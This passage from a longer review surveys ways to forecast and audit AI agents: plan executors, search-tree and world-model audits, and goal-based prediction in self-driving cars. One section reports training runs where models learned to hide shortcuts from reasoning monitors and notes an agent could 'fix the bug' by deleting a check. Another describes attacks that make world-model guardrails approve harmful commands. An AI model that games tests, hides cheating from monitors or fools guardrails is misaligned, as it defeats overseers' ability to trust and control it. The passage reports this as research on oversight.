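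The best executor raised the rate from 48%, with the plan only as text, to 92%. On SWE-bench Verified, the hierarchical executor did best, raising DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 36% to 44%. The gains were largest on long tasks.

Only part of search's lead comes from the unfair advantage of getting several attempts. On ALFWorld, the ordinary loop still scored 12 to 38 percentage points lower than search after three attempts with the same judge. Search also requires an environment that can return to its starting point, which is possible in a simulated kitchen but not after an agent has sent an email.

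These results come from using one executor for every task. When DeepSeek-V4 chose the executor itself, it succeeded on 72% of ALFWorld tasks and 42% of SWE-bench Verified issues. Across the models and benchmarks, there was no reliable evidence that the models matched the type of plan to the task better than random choice with the same overall preferences.

The predefined executor is the most attractive for forecasting, because an overseer can read the whole plan in advance and know that it won't change. But it helped DeepSeek-V4 the least. Compared with the plan as text, it raised the success rate by 8 points on ALFWorld and 1 point on SWE-bench Verified, and lowered it by 10 points on WebArena. The benefit of the other executors therefore seems to come more from dividing up the work or trying several plans than from holding the agent to its original list. Gemma was an exception, as the predefined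 executor raised its success rate on ALFWorld from 15% to 52%.

An agent made to follow a plan may also stop before finishing it. On ALFWorld, where each agent had a limited number of actions, DeepSeek-V4 finished every step of a predefined plan on 59% of tasks and every step of a hierarchical plan, which averaged 13 steps, on only 37%. The sequential executor always finished its plans, but it could rewrite the remaining steps, so an overseer who had read only the first version might still have mispredicted the later steps.

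### The freedom inside each step

An executor can keep the steps in order, but it doesn't determine how the agent carries them out. In one published run without an executor, an agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. It found the tomato within four actions, then spent the next 16 opening the microwave, closing it and trying to use it, and never reached the garbage can. An executor could have kept the agent on the heating step or moved it to the next one, but it would not have specified how to work the microwave.

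Vague steps can also hide more serious problems. If a step reads "fix the bug", an agent could follow it by correcting the code or by deleting the check that reveals the error. A more specific step leaves less room for this but is more likely to fail when something unexpected happens. For example, an agent can't carry out "take the mug from the countertop" if the mug is in the sink.

Reading a plan carefully is also a poor way to tell whether it will work. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade ALFWorld plans on their coverage of the goal, choice of tools and order of steps, without seeing what happened next. The correlation between grade and success was never stronger than 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's plans in the ordinary loop tied for the highest average grade, 2.84 out of 3, but the model succeeded on fewer than half of those tasks. A plan can look sensible and still depend on something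 the agent has wrong, or the agent may not follow it.

### When training penalizes what the agent writes

Developers might try to make plans more trustworthy by training agents based on what their plans say, for example by penalizing an agent whenever it writes that it will do something harmful. The agent might then learn to leave the harmful action out of its plan but still take it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google ran into this problem by accident in a small training run. A penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google did not use the run for any production model.

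Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of how often it cheated, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that penalizing the model based on its reasoning made it mention shortcuts less often.

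An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Misleading reasoning can also appear when developers don't penalize the reasoning directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a forum post, reports training runs in which the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the task. These runs used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from its original outputs. The original model would presumably have described an honest attempt too, so the penalty may have preserved that kind of reasoning even as the reward taught the model to cheat.

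Skepticism about written reasoning can go too far. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), an OpenAI researcher argues that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks because they can't do all of the work internally, and that they have difficulty keeping information out of that reasoning even when told to. If so, the text is often part of how a model reaches its decision, and it should be most informative on the difficult tasks that overseers worry about most. Korbak warns that training could weaken both safeguards. Models also differ in how well they control what they write. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any other current model, and nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not yet exist.

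The same problem could arise if developers rewarded agents for following their own plans. An agent could raise its score by writing "investigate the problem, then solve it", which almost any sequence of actions would satisfy. Liu and colleagues suggest using compliance as one signal in training but advise against maximizing it, because agents sometimes need to depart from a plan. An executor avoids part of the problem by keeping the steps in order even if the agent's reasoning is misleading, but it wouldn't detect an agent cheating during a step called "fix the bug".

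## What an auditor can learn from a search tree or a world model

An auditor needs to see the plans an agent rejected, which an overseer who only wants to forecast its next moves can ignore, because the reasons for a choice lie partly in the alternatives. MuZero's most visited rollout lists the moves MuZero will probably make, but leaves out the other moves it considered and the predictions that made them look worse. The full search tree contains both, but it is far larger, and an auditor can use it only if people can interpret the imagined states in it.

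### What a search tree contains

In a search tree, each node is a real or imagined state and each branch is an action that leads to the next one. The agent estimates the value of the states at the ends of the branches and works backward to score the actions available now. Suppose two players move at the same time and the agent looks two rounds ahead. If *T* is the transition model, which predicts the next state, and *V* is the value function, one way to score an action *a* in state *s* is

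$$Q(a)=\min_{b}\,\max_{a'}\,\min_{b'}\,V\big(T(T(s,a,b),a',b')\big)$$

Here *b* is the opponent's action in the first round, and *a′* and *b′* are the two players' actions in the second. The formula assumes that the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the agent, and that the agent makes the best use of its second turn.

An auditor can trace a bad choice to the step that caused it. Suppose the agent gives one action a 70% chance of winning and another 60%, and takes the first. The auditor opens that branch and sees the agent's base regaining health, which the rules don't allow. With the health corrected, *V* gives the first action only 50%, so a fault in *T* changed the decision. If the predicted state had been right and the 70% too high, the fault would have been in *V*.

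Some faults do not show up in the tree. An agent with thousands of possible actions can examine only a few, usually those that a learned ranking puts first, so a good action with a low rank never appears. An auditor also cannot tell from the tree why *V*, normally a neural network, gave the end of a branch a particular number.

### Faults in a strategy-game agent

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried this kind of audit on an agent that plays Tug of War, a two-player game they built with the StarCraft II engine. Each player defends two bases, one in each lane. Every 30 seconds the players choose which buildings to buy, and the buildings produce soldiers that march down the lane and attack automatically. A player wins by destroying an enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base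 loses.

The agent described each position in terms a player would recognize, such as the health of each base and the number of soldiers of each type in each part of a lane. At every decision it considered 20 of its own actions and 10 enemy replies to each, then 5 and 3 in the following round, for a total of 3,000 final states. The auditors could replay a game, stop at any decision and see the agent's estimated chance of winning for each of the 20 actions. The tree first showed only the line of play the agent rated best, and the auditors could expand other branches to compare the predicted positions.

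Three of the system's developers and two designers of the agent spent about four hours looking for faults in 13 games the agent had lost. They learned little from early decisions, because nearly every action had the same estimated chance of winning. They learned more from decisions made just before that estimate dropped sharply, and from those where it varied a lot between actions.

| What the tree contained | Why it was wrong | Faulty part |
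|---|---|---|
| A badly damaged base regained health | Damage is permanent | Transition model |
| The bottom lane held different numbers of soldiers in two branches where both players had acted only in the top lane | The lanes don't affect each other | Transition model |
| The enemy had two soldiers of a type called immortals | It had no building that could produce them | Transition model |
| The agent had a chance of winning after losing a base | The game was already over | Value function, or the search, which should have stopped |
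| Two nearly identical positions led to wins at opposite bases | Such a small difference should not change the outcome so much | Value function |

Once the auditors had found one example of a fault, they could often describe it as a general rule and have a program look for more. They wrote a script that searched every tree from six lost games for predictions that a base would regain health. In four of the six games, the agent made this mistake shortly before it lost, and some of the predicted increases were larger than 10%.

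These auditors had built the agent, so they knew the game and could guess which situations the agent had seldom met in training. We can't tell how many faults they would have found from the replays alone, because nobody tried. The auditors also examined only defeats. The same errors may be common in games the agent wins, in which case they wouldn't explain well why it loses. Lam and colleagues recommend more training in the situations where the predictions failed, but they did not retrain the agent to see whether it played better.

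### Auditors who did not build the agent

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) studied 22 students who had played strategy games but had no expertise in AI. Half could explore the search tree of an agent that played Tug of War. The other half watched the same agent make the same decisions, but saw only its possible actions and the estimated chance of winning with each, which an agent without a world model could also have provided.

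The students with the tree wrote 48 comments that drew on the explanation, and the others wrote 20. Students with the tree reported a fault or called the explanation confusing in nine of their comments, compared with four for the other group. In all four, the students without the tree questioned the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it hadn't spent all its money. Some students with the tree instead identified a specific prediction that had turned out to be false, such as the number of soldiers.

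Dodge, Anderson and colleagues report in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that the comments came from 10 of the 11 students with the tree and 5 of the 11 without it, so a few talkative students don't account for the difference. But the groups were too small for a useful statistical test, and counting the comments doesn't measure their accuracy.

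People can also read too much into a tree. In an earlier stage of the study, which used paper diagrams, several participants felt sure the agent had a long-term plan, such as destroying a particular base, although it looked only two rounds ahead. In the computer version, 10 of the 21 students with usable screen recordings only panned and zoomed, so they saw only the branches the designers had chosen to display first.

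Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, measured how many known faults people could find. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken an AI class, and showed them the search trees behind two of an agent's decisions, which contained ten faults in total. The faults had arisen naturally in training, but the researchers exaggerated some of them because people in pilot tests almost never found them. Everyone saw the same trees, but about half also followed a structured review. They answered questions about what the agent had done, why, and what they would change, and finished one row of the tree before starting another.

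On a score that gave credit for locating and describing each fault, the structured group averaged 23% and the other group 8%. About 18% of the structured group's reports were correct, compared with 12% of the other group's. Even the better group missed most of the faults, although the researchers had already cut the trees from 20 first actions to five. A professional auditor would have more time than the two hours these sessions lasted, but also many more trees to check. The study suggests that auditors need a procedure as well as a readable tree, but it doesn't show what the tree itself contributed, because both groups had it.

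### When the imagined states are unreadable

The Tug of War agent was unusually easy to audit because its world model predicts named quantities, such as a base's health. If it had searched through hidden states like those of the original MuZero, the developers would have seen only blocks of numbers and couldn't have noticed a base regaining health.

MuZero's hidden states only have to lead to the right rewards, values and action choices. Researchers call the underlying aim value equivalence, which means that every policy in a given set has the same value in the model as in the real environment. Two situations that lead to the same rewards can then share one representation. If a delivery robot loses ten points for hitting anything, its model can predict rewards accurately without distinguishing a child from a traffic cone. An auditor might therefore be unable to tell from the model whether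 the robot had recognized the child.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) looks at MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. MuZero's hidden states strongly warped the true layout of the car's possible situations and grouped together those with similar values.

An auditor might still hope to use the model's values to find out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurate those values are in three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. For a sequence of *h* actions, they compared the real rewards *r* with the rewards *u* that the model predicted:

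$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}u_t^{k}\right|$$

When the agent behaved as usual, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew with length, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The researchers also tried every sequence of eight actions in the pole task and every sequence of four actions in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

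In a further test, He and colleagues removed the policy network's guidance, so the search no longer favored the agent's usual actions, and replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. Search then worked somewhat in the pole task, though much less well than with the true rules, and failed completely in the other two. The policy network seems to protect the search by limiting it to actions whose consequences the model predicts well.

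These errors limit what an auditor can learn about a rejected action. The low value MuZero gave the action helps explain why it chose another, but that value may be a poor estimate of what the action would have achieved, so an auditor cannot rely on it to judge whether the choice was a mistake. He et al. caution that their findings may not apply to agents whose models have additional training targets.

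### Training a model to show what auditors need

Developers can add such a target, as Chung and colleagues did when they trained MuZero's model to predict the board. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined the results in more detail. They gave MuZero a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state into a picture, and trained it on two board games and three Atari games. Training then minimizes, in simplified form,

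$$L=L_{\text{reward}}+L_{\text{value}}+L_{\text{policy}}+\lambda L_{\text{picture}}$$

where λ determines how much the pictures count. The original MuZero is the case λ = 0.

The decoder did little harm to MuZero's play. Its rating rose from 1,000 to 1,089 in Go on a small board and from 1,000 to 1,049 in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. Its average score fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout but rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pac-Man. When Guei and colleagues varied λ in Go and Breakout, the scores showed no clear pattern, so most of these differences may be due to chance.

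The pictures were clearest for positions like those in recent training, and got worse for unfamiliar positions and further into the future. Imagined board positions stayed roughly right over long sequences, while the Atari pictures were reliable for only about five steps, the length of the sequences used in training. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from pictures of the present screen. Getting reasonable pictures there required raising λ to 25, but very high values could make training unstable.

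They also decoded a search tree from Gomoku. Legal positions came out clearly, but the tree also contained impossible positions, which came out blurred. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won. MuZero still estimated that Black would win, and such estimates generally stayed accurate for up to ten steps after the end of a game. In Tug of War, however, continuing past the end had made a losing line look better than it was. An auditor who finds an impossible state should therefore check the agent's value estimate for it before concluding that the state affected the agent's choice.

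To add a decoder, developers must also decide in advance what auditors will want to know. A model trained to predict camera images may not show whether a pedestrian has noticed the car, so developers would have to label examples and train the model to predict that too. Even a correct picture doesn't prove that the agent used what it shows. MuZero's search doesn't use the picture, so a pedestrian could appear clearly in it without affecting the plan. To test this, an auditor could remove the pedestrian from the hidden state and see whether the plan changes, much as Bush and colleagues edited the routes in DRC's memory.

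### Why the agent did not do something else

A world model can also help explain an agent that doesn't search at all. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, wanted to help people without AI training understand why an agent had not acted as they expected. They added a reverse world model, which predicts the state before an action from the action and the state that followed it.

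Suppose a robot walks past a stove that its owner expected it to use. The ordinary world model predicts the result of using the stove. The reverse model then uses that result to generate a picture of surroundings in which the robot would probably have used the stove. The owner compares this picture with the real kitchen and may notice that something has moved.

Bayes' rule shows why the picture reflects the agent's habits as well as the workings of the kitchen. If *s* is the earlier state, *a* the action and *s′* the later state, then

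$$P(s\mid a,s')\propto P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,d(s)$$

where π is the policy that produced the training data and *d*(*s*) is how often that data includes state *s*. If the agent seldom took the action in some state, the reverse model is unlikely to generate that state.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on 70 people recruited online. The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a small simulated world, with ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. They then moved, blocked or removed an object, which made the agents fail or work inefficiently. Everyone watched a video and saw four snapshots of each attempt, and 37 people also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. The participants had to identify which object had been affected and what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly.

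People with the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them. Both groups took about the same time. The hardest case was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need, which 27% of people identified with the pictures and 3% without.

The researchers trained each agent in a single unchanging layout because they needed agents that would struggle when something changed. The generated pictures therefore probably looked much like that layout, and an ordinary picture of it might have helped just as much. An agent trained in many different kitchens would be a harder test. People who saw the generated pictures also reported more trust in the system, although they had just watched it go wrong four times.

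The agent was a modified version of DreamerV3, which uses its world model to train a policy network and then acts without searching. The reverse model did not help choose the action, so its picture is a hypothesis about the agent rather than a record of the decision. An auditor could test the hypothesis by rearranging the kitchen to match the picture and checking whether the robot then used the stove.

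Imagined rollouts can also reveal broader patterns in behavior. *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2020) uses a small grid game in which an agent collects fuel and tries to reach a goal before an opponent catches it. The paper trains decision trees to predict whether the agent will succeed, using simple tests on features such as the distance to the opponent. Trees trained on real games were right 86.9% of the time, and those trained on games imagined by a world model were right 85.9%.

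An auditor could therefore learn almost the same rules without running the real agent. But the rules were less informative than those figures suggest, because one outcome was much more common than the other. When successes and failures were weighted equally, accuracy was 66% with real games and 63% with imagined ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Security of world models

An attacker who can make a world model predict wrongly can mislead anyone who relies on it. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) studies text-based models that, like predictive guardrails, check what a command will do before an agent runs it on a real computer. An attacker who can influence the agent's input may be able to cause a wrong prediction that lets a harmful command pass the check.

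Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model were tested on 700 short programs designed to be hard to predict. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the output exactly for 48% of them and Meta's model for 23%. In the hardest of seven categories, Qwen-AgentWorld was wrong 95% of the time. The error rate should be much lower in ordinary use, but an attacker needs to find only one case that works.

Both models also leaned toward predicting success. Programs return an exit code that shows whether they finished normally. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted this code correctly for 97% of the programs that finished normally, but only 49% of those that ran out of time or memory. A reviewer who trusted its predictions would be most likely to miss failures.

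Imgrund and colleagues argue that better training can't remove all the risk, because an approximate model never fully represents the system it imitates. They recommend safeguards but expect these to limit the damage rather than prevent every wrong prediction.

If an agent plans with a corrupted model, its search tree may be readable and correctly explain its choices but contain false states. The developers who audited the Tug of War agent could recognize impossible states because they knew the rules independently of the model. A plausible false state, such as a crossing wrongly shown as empty, would be much harder to spot.

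Auditors can check a model for corruption by comparing its past predictions with what happened, but only for actions the agent took. If a corrupted model makes a safe action look dangerous, the agent will avoid that action, and auditors may never find the error.

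## Predicting vehicles from their goals

A self-driving car has to forecast the vehicles around it only from how they move, because it has no access to their software or their drivers' thoughts. It can treat each driver as a planner by assuming that the driver has a destination and is taking a sensible route there. This worked for the planner in the parcel example, where the forecaster already knew the destination, but a self-driving car has to infer the destination first.

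### Inferring a goal from a path

Ordinary planning starts from a goal and finds a path. Inverse planning starts from part of a path and finds the goals that would make it sensible. For each possible goal *G*, the forecaster calculates two costs. The first, *c*\*, is the cost of the best path to *G* from the place where the vehicle first came into view. The second, *c*⁺, is the cost of the path the vehicle has taken so far plus the best way to finish the trip. The difference is what the driver has wasted if *G* is really the goal, and the more waste a goal implies, the less likely it is:

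$$P(G\mid \text{path})\propto P(G)\,\exp\big(-\beta\,(c^{+}_G-c^{*}_G)\big)$$

Here *P*(*G*) is the probability the forecaster gives the goal before seeing any of the path, and β reflects how efficiently the forecaster assumes people drive. If β is zero, the path doesn't change the forecast, while if β is large, even a small detour almost rules a goal out.

Suppose a car brakes as it approaches a junction where it can go straight on or turn. The cost is the travel time in seconds, β is 1, and both goals are equally likely at first.

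| Goal | Best path | Path so far plus best finish | Time wasted | exp(−waste) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 8 s | 11 s | 3 s | 0.05 | 8% |
| Turn | 12 s | 12.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.61 | 92% |

Braking wastes three seconds if the driver is going straight on, but very little time if the driver has to slow for a turn anyway. The forecaster then plans a route from the car's current position to each goal, and gives the turning route a probability of 92% and the straight route 8%.

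### A tree search that uses other drivers' goals

*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt et al., 2020) builds this method into a self-driving system called IGP2. IGP2 uses the map to list possible goals, such as nearby exits, and searches for the best way to reach each one using standard maneuvers like following a lane, changing lanes or giving way. It compares the options on factors including time, comfort and safe distances.

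The car then plans its own maneuvers with a Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search MuZero uses. Once a second, it simulates 30 possible drives. In each, it randomly picks a goal and a route for each of the other vehicles, weighted by probability, and tests a sequence of its own maneuvers against them.

Albrecht and colleagues tested the system in four simulated situations, with 100 randomized versions of each. They compared it with two cars that used the same tree search but made simpler predictions. One predicted that other vehicles would stay in their lane at the same speed, and the other always waited for oncoming traffic with priority to pass. The table gives average driving times.

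| Situation | Inferring goals | Assuming constant speed | Always waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead changes lanes before an exit | 6.0 s | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Car waits to turn at a junction | 7.2 s | 9.8 s | 12.9 s |
| Car prepares to leave a roundabout | 8.5 s | 10.5 s | 10.9 s |
| Car stops and leaves a gap in a queue | 10.8 s | 12.8 s | 16.8 s |

In every version, the system assigned the true goal a higher probability as it saw more of the other car's path. It still identified the goal when the researchers deleted an entire lane change from the record, because it filled the gap with the best path between the remaining pieces.

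The predictions are easy to explain. In the second situation, a car slows down and waits at a junction. It would have no reason to stop if it were going straight on or turning left, so it is probably turning right across the traffic. It will therefore wait for an oncoming car to pass, which gives the self-driving car time to pull out. Albrecht and colleagues gave an explanation like this for each situation, but did not test whether they helped people understand or predict the car.

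The simulated drivers were easier to predict than real ones would be, because they chose from the same set of maneuvers that IGP2 assumed. To test odd driving, the researchers had the other car slow down as if to leave the roundabout or let someone in, then suddenly accelerate straight ahead. A version of IGP2 that planned only for the most likely goal and route crashed in 2–3% of these runs. The full version never crashed, because it had also planned for less likely goals. In normal traffic, this extra planning slowed it by at most 0.4 seconds on average.

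### Hidden reasons for braking

A driver may also brake for something the forecaster can't see. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) opens with the example of a car that stops and leaves a gap in front of it. IGP2 could infer that the driver is letting others merge, as it did correctly in the queue. But the driver may be waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car hidden behind a building, and anyone who enters the gap will drive into the oncoming car's path.

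Their repair is to infer the goal and the hidden object together. The forecaster calculates the two costs for every combination of goal *G* and hidden situation *z*:

$$P(G,z\mid \text{path})\propto P(G)\,P(z)\,\exp\big(-\beta\,(c^{+}_{G,z}-c^{*}_{G,z})\big)$$

In the junction example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the braking car is blocking the forecaster's view of a pedestrian. With a pedestrian in the road, braking is sensible whichever way the driver is going, so assume it wastes only 0.2 seconds for either goal. The formula then raises the probability of a pedestrian from 10% to 22%, and the probability that the car is going straight on from 8% to 17%. The car is still most likely to be turning, but a 22% chance of a pedestrian is a good reason to slow down.

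Hanna and colleagues tested joint inference in four simulated scenarios in which something was hidden from the self-driving car. It always gave the true goal a higher probability than goal recognition alone did. In one scenario, a hidden stopped car made the visible car slow down before a junction, and goal recognition alone inferred the wrong goal. Joint inference also led to fewer collisions. In a further test on three of the scenarios, the self-driving car could detect the hidden object once it came into view. It avoided every collision with joint inference, but with goal recognition alone it sometimes detected the danger too late.

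Allowing for hidden objects takes more computation and sometimes makes the forecast less certain. With three goals and four blind spots that may each hide a vehicle, the forecaster has to make 96 plans for each car it watches, instead of 6. When nothing was hidden, goal recognition alone was more accurate because it didn't consider obstacles that weren't there. Someone also has to list the possible hidden objects in advance, and the experiments included only one at a time.

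### Learning from recorded traffic

Real drivers aren't limited to a list of maneuvers and don't always take the best path, so a network trained on recorded traffic might predict them better than a planner can. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) compared both approaches on drone recordings of junctions and roundabouts. Overall, the network, an LSTM, assigned a higher probability to the true goal than the other methods did. Small decision trees trained on the same recordings came second, and beat IGP2's inverse planning at three of four locations.

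When the researchers trained the network and the trees on seven roundabouts and tested them on another, both did better than IGP2, even though inverse planning should have an advantage in unfamiliar places because it doesn't depend on training data. One handicap was that IGP2 uses only what a vehicle does after it comes into view, whereas a trained method can also learn from where the vehicle first appears. For example, a car that is already in the exit lane when it appears is probably going to exit.

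Like the methods it beat, the network chose from a list of possible goals, and its inputs included the angle and distance to each one. It differed from those methods in how it connected behavior to a goal, so the result doesn't mean that goals are useless for forecasting.

The trees have an advantage for auditors because a program can prove facts about them that hold for every possible input. For example, the researchers proved that in one type of junction, hiding the oncoming traffic never makes the trees more certain where a car is going. When another check failed, the program produced a counterexample in which the car had stopped for another vehicle 8.5 meters ahead. The trees run in 26 milliseconds. *GRIT* (2021), an earlier version, took 5 milliseconds but needed separate trees for each location and couldn't handle missing information.

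Combining the two approaches can improve accuracy. *Flash* (Antonello, Dobre and colleagues, 2022) gets possible goals from the map, uses small networks to predict speeds, and updates the probability of each goal by comparing its earlier predictions with what the vehicle did. On recorded highway traffic, its error after five seconds was 3.62 meters, compared with 3.98 for the best competing network and 6.70 for assuming constant velocity. After one second, *Flash* and that network tied at 0.51 meters. This makes sense because a car's momentum largely determines where it will be in one second, while over five seconds it matters more whether the driver changes lanes or takes an exit.

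These comparisons are several years old and cover only a few kinds of road, so they don't show how well inverse planning would do against the latest networks. More recent tests of driving systems mostly measure how well a car drives, which is a different skill from predicting a human driver.

### Predicting a driver and driving well

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared these skills in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, using nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In its open-loop test, the simulator replays a recording, and a planner scores well if the path it proposes for the next eight seconds is close to the one the human driver took. In the closed-loop tests, the planner controls the car for 15 seconds and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, slow progress and uncomfortable driving. The other vehicles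 either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple rule for reacting to the car.

All scores are out of 100 and come from Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
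| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learning | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's path | Recording | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The planners that best predicted the human driver generally drove worst. PDM-Open, which had the highest open-loop score of any planner, is a small network whose only inputs are the center of the lane and the car's recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. Those inputs are enough to extend a human's path plausibly, but when the network drives, its small errors add up, and in one example the car leaves the road.

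IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, follows the center of a lane and sets its acceleration by a formula that dates from 2000:

$$\text{acceleration}=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^{*}/s)^{2}$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the distance to the vehicle ahead, *s*\* the desired distance, and *a* the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how sharply acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. When the researchers reduced *a* from 1.0 to 0.1 meters per second squared, IDM's open-loop score, which measures how closely it matches human paths, rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score, which measures how well it drives, fell from 77 to 54 in reactive traffic.

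PDM-Closed is an explicit planner built on IDM. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates the resulting 15 paths for four seconds, and follows the one that scores best for safety, progress and comfort. Its scoring rule closely resembles nuPlan's, which probably helps its closed-loop results. It also had a detailed map and perfect information about nearby objects.

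PDM-Hybrid drives exactly like PDM-Closed, though it seems to do both tasks well. A network makes its planned path more human-like only beyond the first two seconds, and the car's controller uses only the first two seconds before the planner makes a new path. This adjustment raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score in reactive traffic dropped to 58.

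A car's plan can be a poor guide to what the car will do. Most of PDM-Hybrid's eight-second path is a prediction of what a human would do, and the car never has to follow that part. An overseer would do better to read the part that controls the car, or to run the rules forward.

### How later planners changed the scores

Learned planners have since caught up in closed-loop driving. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that FlowDrive, which learns from recorded driving, scores 91.2 in recorded traffic and 85.4 in reactive traffic. In the same comparison, GIGAFLOW, which reinforcement learning rewarded for driving well rather than for matching people, scores 93.8 in reactive traffic, ahead of PDM-Closed. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists CaRL, also trained by reinforcement learning, at 91.3 in recorded traffic and 90.6 in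 reactive traffic. Planners therefore no longer need rules to score high. The reinforcement learning results also fit the 2023 finding that copying people is a poor way to learn to drive.

Le Large and colleagues combined both types of planner in a system called Mosaic. It takes one path from PDM-Closed and another from a version of FlowDrive with added rules. It rejects any path that it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, scores the remaining paths, and brakes hard if neither passes. Mosaic scored 95.6 in recorded traffic and 94.2 in reactive traffic, and had 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 25 for either planner alone. An auditor can look up which planner's path Mosaic chose at each step and why it rejected the other, but not why the learned planner proposed its path.

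There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. The online version of the benchmark is unavailable, so researchers often use Val14 both to choose their best model and to report its result, as *Sequence of Expert* (2025) points out. The simulated traffic also favors rule-based planners. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), where other vehicles react more realistically, rule-based planners and a hybrid planner scored lower than in the original simulator.

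Better predictions of other drivers may not improve a planner much. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, gave several planners the true future movements of nearby vehicles. The score of PDM-Closed, which normally assumes constant velocity, rose only from 92.8 to 93.8 in recorded traffic. A learned planner called DTPP dropped from 64.5 to 53.7. Removing predictions cut PDM-Closed's score to 41.1, so planners do need a forecast, but a crude one is usually enough on Val14.

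On interPlan, a set of harder scenarios, PDM-Closed's main problem was that its candidate paths never included lane changes. When Distelzweig and colleagues added paths along other lanes, its score rose from 42 to 64.

Forecasts matter more when another driver behaves dangerously. Look took UniAD, a network that turns camera images into a driving path, and replaced only its final planning stage with textbook planners. In a simulator with realistic images, the best of them raised the average score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It gained 18.8 points in scenarios with a stationary car and 17.8 with an oncoming one, but nothing when another car steered toward it. UniAD didn't forecast the turn, so the planner steered clear of a path the other car never took.

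Look's results also complicate the contrast between human-like and good driving. In the open-loop test, the best textbook planner averaged 0.74 meters from the human's path over three seconds, compared with 0.95 meters for UniAD's own planner. Rule-based planners can therefore match people more closely than a learned planner over a short period, partly because they start from the car's measured speed and acceleration. But the textbook planner that matched people most closely was not the one that drove best.

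### Good drivers that other drivers misjudge

A forecaster trained on human driving learns what people usually do, but a car that drives by rules may do something else just as safely. In one of Dauner and colleagues' examples, the rule-based planner IDM takes a different lane from the human driver and stays safely on the road. A forecaster that had correctly learned the human's choice would have predicted the wrong lane. Inverse planning could make a similar mistake if it used a typical human's cost function. For example, it might infer from a cautious car's long wait at a clear junction that the car's goal was to turn.

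An overseer with the car's code could avoid these mistakes. PDM-Closed compares only 15 paths using written rules, so the overseer can run them in a simulator and see which path the planner would choose. Other drivers can't do this, so an explicit planner that its developer can easily forecast can still surprise them.

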